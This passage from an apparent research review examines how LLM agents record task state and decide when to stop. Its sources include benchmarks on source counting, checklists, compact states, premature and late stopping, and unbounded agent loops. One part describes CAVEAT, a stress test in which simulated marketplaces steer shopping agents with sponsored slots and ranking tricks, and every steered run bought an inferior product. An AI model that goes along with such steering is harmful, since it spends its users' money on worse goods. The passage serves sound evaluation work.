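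Wrong matches explain most of the twins that CERTIFY answered. Typically, the model accepted a page about a person or thing with a similar name. An added check accepts a match only if all the main words of the page's title appear in the requirement or another model call confirms the subject. This check lowered the share of twins answered from 20.6% to 8.2% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 13.2% to 7.6% on MuSiQue. A larger collection contains more pages with similar names. When Zhang and Sun searched 21 million Wikipedia passages using only the title check, correct decisions fell to 63.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and to 50.0% on MuSiQue, where the system did no better than always abstaining.

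Like other coverage checks, CERTIFY cannot detect a requirement missing from its list, and it accepts a misprinted date. Requirements written by the model worked about as well as the datasets' own annotations, but benchmark questions are more regular in form than most people's questions.

All this matching is expensive. CERTIFY made 17 model calls per question on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 22 on MuSiQue, against four for Search-R1.

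### Copies of a source, and sources not yet found

CERTIFY measures support for a value by counting the passages that state it, whether or not they copied one another. In *GraphEcho*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) test whether models mistake repetition for independent confirmation. They built graphs around 800 invented claims and varied the number of paths to a claim separately from the number of sources behind those paths, keeping the wording of the evidence the same. The table shows the probability each model assigned to a claim when all the evidence supported it.

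| Model | One source, one path | One source, five paths | Five sources, five paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.0% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.2% | 71.7% | 79.6% |

Repetition inflated the apparent support in Qwen3-4B, which was hardly more confident with five separate sources than with five paths to one source. Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini became less confident when a source was repeated. But when one source supported the claim and another contradicted it, repeating the supporting source raised their probabilities by 4.7 and 5.5 percentage points, without changing their verdicts. Qwen3-1.7B switched its verdict, choosing "supported" 69 percentage points more often.

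Wang and colleagues also let agents explore the graphs for up to six moves. Showing Qwen3-4B an identifier for each source did not help, as 42.5% of its verdicts were correct with identifiers and 43.1% without. Telling it to count distinct sources did not help either. Merging the paths that led to the same source raised accuracy to 83.3%. The identifiers already contained the necessary information, but the agent used it only when the record no longer listed the copies separately. The size of this gain calls for some caution because "mixed" was the right verdict in three of the four conditions, so always answering "mixed" would have scored 75%.

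Merging copies doesn't help with sources the agent hasn't found yet. Suppose it has found one source for a claim and one against. In one test condition, these are the only sources, and the right verdict is "mixed". In another, four more supporting sources remain, and the right verdict is "supported". The evidence found so far is the same in both, so even with a perfect record of it, the agent can't tell whether to stop. Counting unexplored paths doesn't help either, since both graphs have six paths in total. The agent needs to know which paths share a source, and on the open web it would also have to estimate how many sources exist.

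Training made this problem worse in one respect. Wang and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B for correct verdicts, accurate source counts and new sources, and penalised repeated visits. Its accuracy rose to 87.1%, and the share of moves that revisited a known source fell from about 42% to 4%. But it stopped after roughly two moves. Where six sources were available, it reached about a third of them, down from more than four-fifths before training. On real scientific claims, its accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

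### Recording which steps are finished

An agent carrying out a project has to decide when each step is finished. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, kept the tasks and models fixed and varied how the agent received information about which steps were finished. A simulated user assigns a plan, such as a procurement project with ten steps. Over 44 turns, the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one and mentions some finished steps again. An episode succeeds only if the agent makes no mistakes. Each figure below comes from 128 episodes.

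| What the agent receives | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning each turn | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Transcript and an accurate checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Transcript and an instruction for this turn | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| The same, with forbidden actions blocked | 98% | 95% | 98% |

When the agent had only the transcript, its most common error was repeating a finished step. An accurate checklist did not reliably prevent this. In one episode, Qwen3-235B wrote that the checklist marked an insurance step as done, then carried out the step again. An accurate state is evidently not enough if the agent's next action doesn't depend on it.

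When the agent kept its own ledger, success rose to 70%, higher than with the accurate checklist, even though nothing verified the ledger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing down a state influences a model more than reading one. When the model reasoned before each turn, it no longer needed the checklist for the ten-step plans. But on 15-step plans with more dependencies, the reasoning model's success still rose from 63% with the transcript to 88% with the checklist.

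### Replacing the transcript

The checklist was added to the transcript, whereas *SKILL.state* (Badhe, Tiwari and Chung, 2026) removes the transcript altogether. At each step, the model sees only fixed instructions, a structured state and the latest observation. It reasons about them, proposes an action and a change to the state, and never sees that reasoning again. The main test simulates a warehouse with 500 shelves and scores the share of events that the agent handles correctly. The table gives results for Gemini-3-Flash.

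| What the model sees | 100 events | 200 events | Tokens for 200 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 84% | 74% | 2.6 million |
| Summary and recent steps | 87% | 84% | 6.2 million |
| Transcript and structured state | 91% | 88% | 5.0 million |
| Structured state only | 94% | 94% | 0.12 million |

A model given both the transcript and the structured state did worse than one given the state alone. Old entries in the transcript can mislead the model. When someone moved an item without telling the agents, those with a history kept acting on the old location for five to eight turns after the correction arrived, while the agent with only a structured state adjusted at once.

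Prompt length alone doesn't explain the result. When Badhe and colleagues cut the transcript to about the length of the structured prompt, the score at 100 events fell to 18%, and a summary of that length scored 52%. On 100 computer-security exercises, the solve rate was 54.2% with the structured state and 43.2% with the transcript. The structured state included a record of the hypotheses already tested, which Badhe and colleagues credit with preventing repeated commands.

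People designed the fields for each of those tasks. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) searches for the fields automatically. A language model proposes short programs that compute the new state from the old one, the last action and the latest observation, and an evolutionary search keeps the best programs. A program qualifies if the same agent, given this state instead of the full history, keeps at least 90% of its success. This is a looser requirement than sufficiency in the statistical sense, because the state has to preserve only one agent's performance, not every relevant probability.

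The agent, based on GPT-5.6 Luna, worked on household tasks and science experiments in text simulations. On simple fetch-and-place tasks, the learned state cut the average input per step by 71%, from 281 tokens to 82, while the success rate fell from 100% to 96%. The program recorded where the agent was, what it was holding and which places it had searched. An agent needs the same information to tell whether a search is finished.

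The reduction in length varied greatly between tasks. The state was only 7% shorter than the full history when the agent had to place two objects, and 5% longer for experiments on forces. In both cases the program had kept much of the recent history. Across all ten task types, success did not change detectably. The search produced a separate program for each type, so the results do not suggest that one compact state would work for all of them.

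### Recording beliefs and gaps

A record can also list what the agent still lacks. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PoS, a system whose state combines an estimate of the current situation with two kinds of gap: things to find out and things to do. Another model call checks each update for contradictions and checks that the evidence supports it.

Because the gaps are separate entries, a program can measure whether the agent is making progress on them. PoS calculates a health score over a recent window of rounds:

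$$H = 1 - \max_X\, P_X \max(S, R).$$

Here $P_X$ is the share of gaps of type $X$ that stay open throughout the window, $S$ is the share of rounds without progress, and $R$ measures how often the same situation recurs. Suppose three of four open questions persist, no other gaps are open, 80% of rounds make no progress and $R$ is below 0.8. The score is then $1 - 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. If the score falls to a threshold, PoS prompts the agent to change course, for instance by avoiding an action it keeps repeating.

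PoS beat the transcript on all four benchmarks with all three models. With Qwen3.7-Plus, success on household tasks rose from 62.7% to 88.8%, and accuracy in diagnosing computer-system failures rose from 24.3% to 38.8%. However, PoS also checks updates and redirects the agent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the record. PoS also used about five times as many tokens on the failure-diagnosis benchmark. Other ways of managing the history sometimes did worse than leaving it unchanged. On LOCA-Bench, a set of long tasks, a method that keeps the parts of the history predicted to be relevant scored 17.3%, compared with 43.6% for the transcript.

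*BeliefRAG* (Pu, 2026) reduces the evidence to a few numbers. Pu argues that low confidence can mean that a fact is missing, that passages disagree or that the evidence is weak, and that each problem calls for a different action. The system therefore tracks sufficiency, reliability, conflict, uncertainty, the size of the gap and cost, and uses them to choose whether to search, rephrase the query, check the evidence, answer or abstain. With gpt-oss-120b, it averaged an F1 score of 57.2 on six question sets, compared with 55.5 for a fixed schedule of searches, and used 39% fewer tokens.

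It isn't clear how much the six numbers contributed. Several of them overlap, and the decision to answer uses a separate estimate of whether the model can answer correctly, rather than the recorded sufficiency. That estimate did matter, because when Pu shuffled it among similar states, accuracy on multi-step questions fell from 68.5% to 65.0%. Removing weak passages and searching for replacements added about five points. Unlike CERTIFY's open requirements, a number for the size of a gap also doesn't identify which fact the agent should look for.

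### Errors and omissions in a structured record

A system has to interpret what it reads to enter a fact in a structured record, so a misreading becomes part of the state. If the film agent records 1985 as the release date and discards the page, nothing in the state shows that 1985 was the date of a re-release. If the agent kept a transcript instead, a later round could reread the page and correct the mistake.

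Even a low error rate in matching requests to steps can greatly reduce an agent's success. When Zhang and colleagues had another model reword the user's requests in their project test, the share that the software matched to the right step fell from 100% to about 97.7%, or roughly one error per 44-turn episode. Success fell from 92% to 58% for agents that received instructions, and from 100% to 78% when the software also blocked actions. The rewording did not lower success for agents that had only the transcript.

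Deliberately corrupting the record with about two wrong entries per episode cut success with blocking from 98% to 41%. A single false "done" entry was enough to ruin an episode, because the software then blocked a step that was still needed. Later rounds can't repair this kind of premature stop. In a different benchmark, the agent had to recognise from ordinary text when an action was due. There, Qwen3.6-35B scored 55% when the software decided which actions to block, 63% with the transcript, and 72% when it was simply shown the record.

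Checking entries before accepting them reduces such errors. Without its checks, PoS fell from 88.8% to 73.9% on the household tasks, and from 56.4% to 44.6% on LOCA-Bench, barely above the transcript's score. But the checking component used nearly half of PoS's tokens on the failure-diagnosis benchmark. Weaker models also have trouble maintaining a record. With the structured state, Gemma-4-31B scored 42% on 100 warehouse events, and 68% of its errors came from overwriting or deleting entries it should have kept.

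An accurate record can still be incomplete. Badhe and colleagues identify three situations in which a compact state is inadequate: nobody knows in advance which fields it needs, an observation turns out to matter only later, or the task is about the history itself, as in an audit. The second is a particular problem for stopping. Suppose the film agent discards a page that mentions neither title, then learns that *The Night of Tricks* was also released under a name that appeared on that page. The state correctly shows that the date is missing, but it no longer contains what the page said. If the next search returns the same page, a novelty rule will count it as old material and may stop the run.

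A full transcript has no such omissions, and Chittepu and colleagues call it sufficient by construction, but the warehouse results show that a model may still fail to use what it contains. Keeping the transcript and repeating its relevant parts can help. In the project test, Qwen3-235B failed almost every episode when retrieved excerpts replaced most of the transcript. When the same kind of excerpts accompanied the full transcript, success rose from 38% to 67%, higher than with the accurate checklist.

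## Stopping failures in agent run logs and deployed systems

Controlled tests show what can make an agent stop at the wrong time, but not how often this happens outside those tests. Researchers estimate that from run logs, which record the steps an agent takes. A log shows where the agent stopped and, if the right answer is known, whether the result was wrong. It can't show what would have happened under a different stopping rule, because it contains only the steps the agent took.

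### Deciding which stops were failures

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) define three stopping failures in *Diagnosing with Insights*. Premature termination is roughly a premature stop, termination miss is roughly a late stop, and a step loop occurs when the agent repeats earlier steps for no good reason. They drew these categories from failed runs they had studied and from earlier lists, including Cemri and colleagues' 2025 taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, which covers older models.

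Even strong models have difficulty applying such labels to long runs. When Bi and colleagues asked models to diagnose failed runs directly, the best of them, GPT-5.1, was right only 18% of the time. Their own tool, AgentScope, first turns the run into a graph of reasoning steps and actions, then checks for each type of failure separately. At best, it found the step responsible in 78% of runs from automatically generated agent systems and 34% of runs from hand-built ones. They made their own test set by inserting failures into successful runs, so it doesn't measure how often failures occur naturally.

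Other researchers make labelling easier by asking a narrower question, such as whether one set of search results was sufficient, or by choosing tasks with a single best outcome.

### Answering without good evidence

SeekBench, which Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, covers 28,493 runs by search agents on seven question sets. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged whether the results of each search were sufficient and clear, and evidence counted as good only if it was both. On a sample of 190 runs, the model's labels agreed substantially with those of human annotators.

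The table shows how often each agent answered without ever having good evidence, and how often it had good evidence but gave no answer. All the agents are either versions of Qwen2.5-7B or agents trained by reinforcement learning.

| Agent | Answered without good evidence | Had good evidence, gave no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| Untrained, with examples in the prompt | 51.1% | 2.4% |
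| DeepResearcher | 46.1% | 4.8% |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 4.7% |
| ASearcher | 34.3% | 4.4% |
| Search-R1 | 22.6% | 18.7% |

The average for the four trained agents is 35.3%, less than half the 76.5% that *DoGBench* quotes from the same study. The higher figure appears only once, in an appendix on the timing of answers, and isn't defined separately. No agent in the table is close to 76.5%, so the two figures can't measure the same thing. The table is the safer source, and it suggests that training made premature answers less common, though Search-R1 also failed to answer much more often.

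The labels could be wrong in either direction. GPT-4.1-mini compared each set of results with the search query that produced them, not with the user's original question, so some premature stops would go unnoticed. In the Lost Gravity example, a page naming Mack Rides would count as sufficient for a search about who built the ride, although the agent would still not know the country. However, results that mention two films with the same title count as unclear, even if the agent picks the right one.

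Trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% when they answered without any. Waiting for better evidence might raise accuracy, but we can't tell by how much from this comparison, because hard questions tend to produce both poor evidence and wrong answers.

### Stopping at the first acceptable result

In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (September 2026) tested shopping agents in nine simulated online marketplaces that they built. They wrote requests that exactly one product satisfied best, so the right outcome is a matter of fact. Each marketplace has a neutral version and a version that steers buyers towards other products, for instance through sponsored slots, ranking or late disclosure of costs. Both versions have the same products and true prices.

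The hardest set has five tasks, each with 2,112 products across 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6-Sol, at high reasoning effort, bought the best product in 90% of runs in the neutral version but in none of the 50 runs in the steered version. All 50 steered runs stopped on page 1 with a product that met the stated requirements but was not the best. These marketplaces combine eight steering methods to stress-test agents, so the result does not estimate how often shopping agents fail on real sites.

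The 90% score doesn't show that the agent had a good rule for when to stop searching in the neutral version. If the products had appeared in random order, the best one would have been on the first page about once in 88 tasks. The usual ranking, or the agent's use of filters and sorting, must have placed it among the results the agent saw. The agent may have followed much the same stopping rule in both versions and been lucky with the first page in one.

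A smaller experiment suggests that agents also favor what they see first. Li and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Before the move, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. After it, they looked at the product in all 60 and bought it in 48.

Li and colleagues could not show from the logs alone that a better stopping rule would have helped, so they reran the hard tasks with changes to the agent. One change added a tool that the agent could call before buying to argue, from its evidence, that it had searched enough and that no unresolved fact could change its choice. The other gave the agent a fixed written list of the user's requirements.

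| Change to the agent | Best product bought |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Instructions to search broadly and verify | 13.3% |
| List of requirements only | 6.7% |
| Verification tool only | 66.7% |
| List and verification tool | 80.0% |

The instructions had much the same content as the two tools and, across the tests, lengthened runs nearly as much. The improvement therefore seems to come mostly from making the agent justify its decision to stop, although each percentage after the first is based on only about 15 runs.

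Agents also stop at the first plausible result when nobody is steering them. *DoGBench* asks coding agents to update a product's documentation in response to a software change or a reported gap. An audit of 1,267 submissions traced each problem to one or more causes in the run. In 30.1% of submissions, the agent found a reasonable page to edit and stopped looking for other pages that the same change affected. In 33.1%, it stopped before reaching the decisive evidence and relied on an assumption instead.

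Such stops are hard to detect from the length of a run. The audit found no clear relationship between the cause of a failure and the number of turns or tokens, because an agent can stop investigating early and then spend a long time drafting. Agents also put hardly any more effort into harder items, with correlations of about 0.03 between difficulty and three measures of effort. Two of the audit's authors work for a company that builds documentation agents. Assigning causes to a run also takes more judgement than checking a purchase.

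*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) reports similar behaviour in an agent that had to improve the wildfire component of an ecosystem model. The agent tended to settle on the first mechanism that looked defensible and write its report after one shallow pass. An outside program then reopened some of these runs. In one, it made the agent try further combinations, but the agent still kept the original model. In *HALT*, forced continuation roughly doubled accuracy on incomplete searches, so forcing an agent to continue can help a lot or not at all. Srinivasan and Paragiri studied one task and a few runs, and give no failure rates.

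### Searching long after the last useful document

The SeekBench logs also contain late stops. One agent, asked who won the first *Celebrity Big Brother*, retrieved a page naming Jack Dee as the winner. It then wrote that it still had to find the winner, continued searching, and eventually answered "Jack Dee".

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, measured this behaviour in six agents on BrowseComp-Plus, the set of 830 difficult research questions. Human annotators had already marked the documents containing evidence for each question, so no model had to judge what the agents found.

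| Agent | Accuracy | Median searches | Runs that gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 14 | 9.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 22 | 16.5% |
| Deepseek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 21 | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 19 | 1.3% |
| Tongyi-DR | 52.2% | 30 | 38.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 33 | 12.8% |

Depending on the agent, 77.5–93.6% of searches added no new evidence. Many of these searches came before the agent had found anything useful, so this percentage does not measure late stopping. The number of searches after the last one that added evidence is a closer measure, and its median was one for GLM 5.1 and 19 for gpt-oss-120b.

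Failed runs were about two to three times as long as successful ones. In roughly half to two-thirds of the failed runs, the agent never found a document from which it could have derived the answer. Liu, Mao and colleagues therefore describe the long tail as "not simply a stopping failure", because the agent is still searching for an answer it doesn't have. Ending these runs sooner would save money but would not correct the answers. As in a belief trap, more rounds are not expected to bring progress, and the agent needs a different query or permission to give up.

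Searches that an agent ran after finding the first document sufficient for an answer are more likely to show that it stopped too late. Between 58% and 74% of these searches added nothing new, though some may have been reasonable checks.

Liu, Mao and colleagues also used the logs to estimate how a limit of 20 searches would affect accuracy. They counted the successful runs that had found a sufficient document within 20 searches, or that had succeeded without one, and concluded that each agent would keep at most 86–92% of its accuracy. The true figure could be lower, because the estimate assumes that an agent stopped after 20 searches would have given the same answer it gave later.

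The research agents and the shopping agent seem to fail in opposite ways, but both failures could come from stopping only when an answer looks plausible. An agent that does this will stop too soon if a poor answer looks plausible, and will go on too long if no answer does. This is only a conjecture, since the studies used different models and tasks.

### Failing to notice that a task is finished

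An unnecessary action on someone's computer can undo a finished task, whereas an unnecessary search usually just wastes time. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,258 commands that eight blind people gave to a computer-use agent over three weeks of everyday work. The agent ran on GPT-5, and the researchers later repeated the commands with four other models. Four people labelled the results.

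In one run, the agent created a new Excel sheet as requested but did not report that it had finished. It kept activating the same control and created more sheets.

Kodandaram and colleagues found termination failures in 410 of 2,148 partial completions (19.1%), and the figure for GPT-5 alone was 17.6%. These percentages don't measure late stops alone, because the category includes stopping too early, continuing without meaningful change and repeating an action. Some agents may also repeat actions because they lose track of the state, as when agents with only a transcript repeated finished steps in a simulated project.

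The 410 cases are 6.5% of the 6,290 attempts the five models made. That figure excludes any stopping failures among attempts that made no valid progress, because the study counts those attempts as outright failures, along with loops that went nowhere.

The count also depends on how the categories are defined. An agent asked to save a Word document as a PDF chose the right format but never clicked the final Save button. Kodandaram and colleagues describe this separately, as a missing final action, although the user would probably say the agent had stopped too soon. Participants avoided some sensitive tasks and gave up on others that had failed before, so the sample leaves out work they might have wanted to delegate.

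### Loops with no effective limit

An agent's stopping rule is part of a program, and some programs let the agent run forever. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could run forever. Their scanner traces paths by which a model's output, a tool's result or an error can lead to another model call, and checks whether any firm limit covers the whole path. It reported 74 suspected cases. Human reviewers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

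| What keeps the loop going | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Retries after an error or rejected output | 17 |
| Repeated requests for tools | 16 |
| Conversation between agents | 14 |
| Workflow steps that lead back to one another | 9 |
| Messages that return to the agent | 7 |
| Delegation, evaluation or a repeated agent run | 5 |

LiteRAG asks a model for a plan and repeats the request until it gets one that the program can read and accept, with no limit on the number of attempts. When an assistant published by NVIDIA receives an empty response from its model, it adds a message asking for "a real output" and calls the model again. Both loops normally end only when the model produces a suitable response.

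In the second loop, each attempt also uses more input tokens than the last, because the history keeps growing. If every attempt adds 1,000 tokens and the program sends the full history each time, ten attempts use 55,000 input tokens and 100 use about 5 million. Hou and colleagues found this kind of growth in 19 of the 68 cases.

The affected projects make up 0.7% of the sample. This is probably an underestimate, because two other methods found seven cases that the scanner had missed, and the scanner covers only Python projects built with eight common frameworks. The study examined code rather than runs, so it shows that these loops could continue indefinitely but not how often they did. It also excludes agents that have a limit but make no progress before reaching it, such as a search agent that uses its whole budget on useless queries.

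### Limits and effort settings

The frameworks already provide ways to stop these loops. According to Hou and colleagues, LangChain and CrewAI can limit the number of iterations, LangGraph has a recursion limit, and AutoGen lets developers set termination conditions. OpenAI's Agents SDK has a maximum number of turns and raises an error when a run exceeds it. However, developers may leave such limits out, disable them or apply them to the wrong part of the program.

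A ten-turn limit may not stop an agent if a second model evaluates its answer and sends it back for revision. Unless the number of revisions is also limited, the system can run forever, ten turns at a time. Hou and colleagues recommend limiting turns and retries, setting timeouts, and capping the size of the message history.

A limit restricts the resources a run can use, but reaching it doesn't show that the work is finished. In the tests by Liu, Mao and colleagues, Tongyi-DR ended 38% of its runs without an answer, mostly because search results had filled the model's context window. A system that reaches a limit can return its best answer so far, abstain or report an error, but the limit doesn't determine which of these is appropriate.

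Effort settings affect stopping less directly. In the general-retail marketplace in *CAVEAT*, where each steered task had about 70 products, raising GPT-5.6-Sol's effort from low to high increased the share of best purchases from 51.7% to 90.0%. GPT-5.5 improved from 11.7% at low effort to 50.0% at medium, but scored 48.3% at high. On the 88-page tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol ran at high effort and still stopped on page 1 every time, so more reasoning evidently did not give it a way to test whether it had covered enough products.

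### Named end states and outside checks

Developers also write stopping rules around an existing agent. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) examined fifty loops from the Loop Library, a public catalogue. The loops are reusable instructions for tools such as Claude Code and Codex, and specify what starts the work, how to check the result and when to stop.

74% of the fifty loops name their possible end states. Macedo recommends five: success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled and exhausted. Separate names prevent a program from treating an exhausted budget as a success, and let the user see what to do next. For instance, a blocked agent may need a password, while a stalled one may need a new approach.

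The loops rely on several kinds of check to decide whether the work is complete:

- Half use a deterministic test, such as whether a program runs without an error.
- A fifth check the output against a rule, such as a required format.
- Three loops wait for slower evidence from actual use, such as a deployment.
- Eleven ask a model to judge the result, and one relies mainly on a person.

Checks of the first two types can run without a person or another model, and the agent can't pass them just by saying it has finished. But Macedo classified the designs without running them, so the survey doesn't show how often these loops stop at the right time. Published loops may also be more carefully designed than the average private one.

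An outside check can still approve the wrong result if it measures too little. In the wildfire task, two versions of the model scored 0.6774 and 0.6767 overall, a difference within the noise. But the first version's score in boreal forests had fallen by 0.086, compared with 0.004 for the second. A rule based on the overall score would have accepted the first version. Srinivasan and Paragiri's program gave a separate model both the overall and the regional results, and the run ended with the second version.
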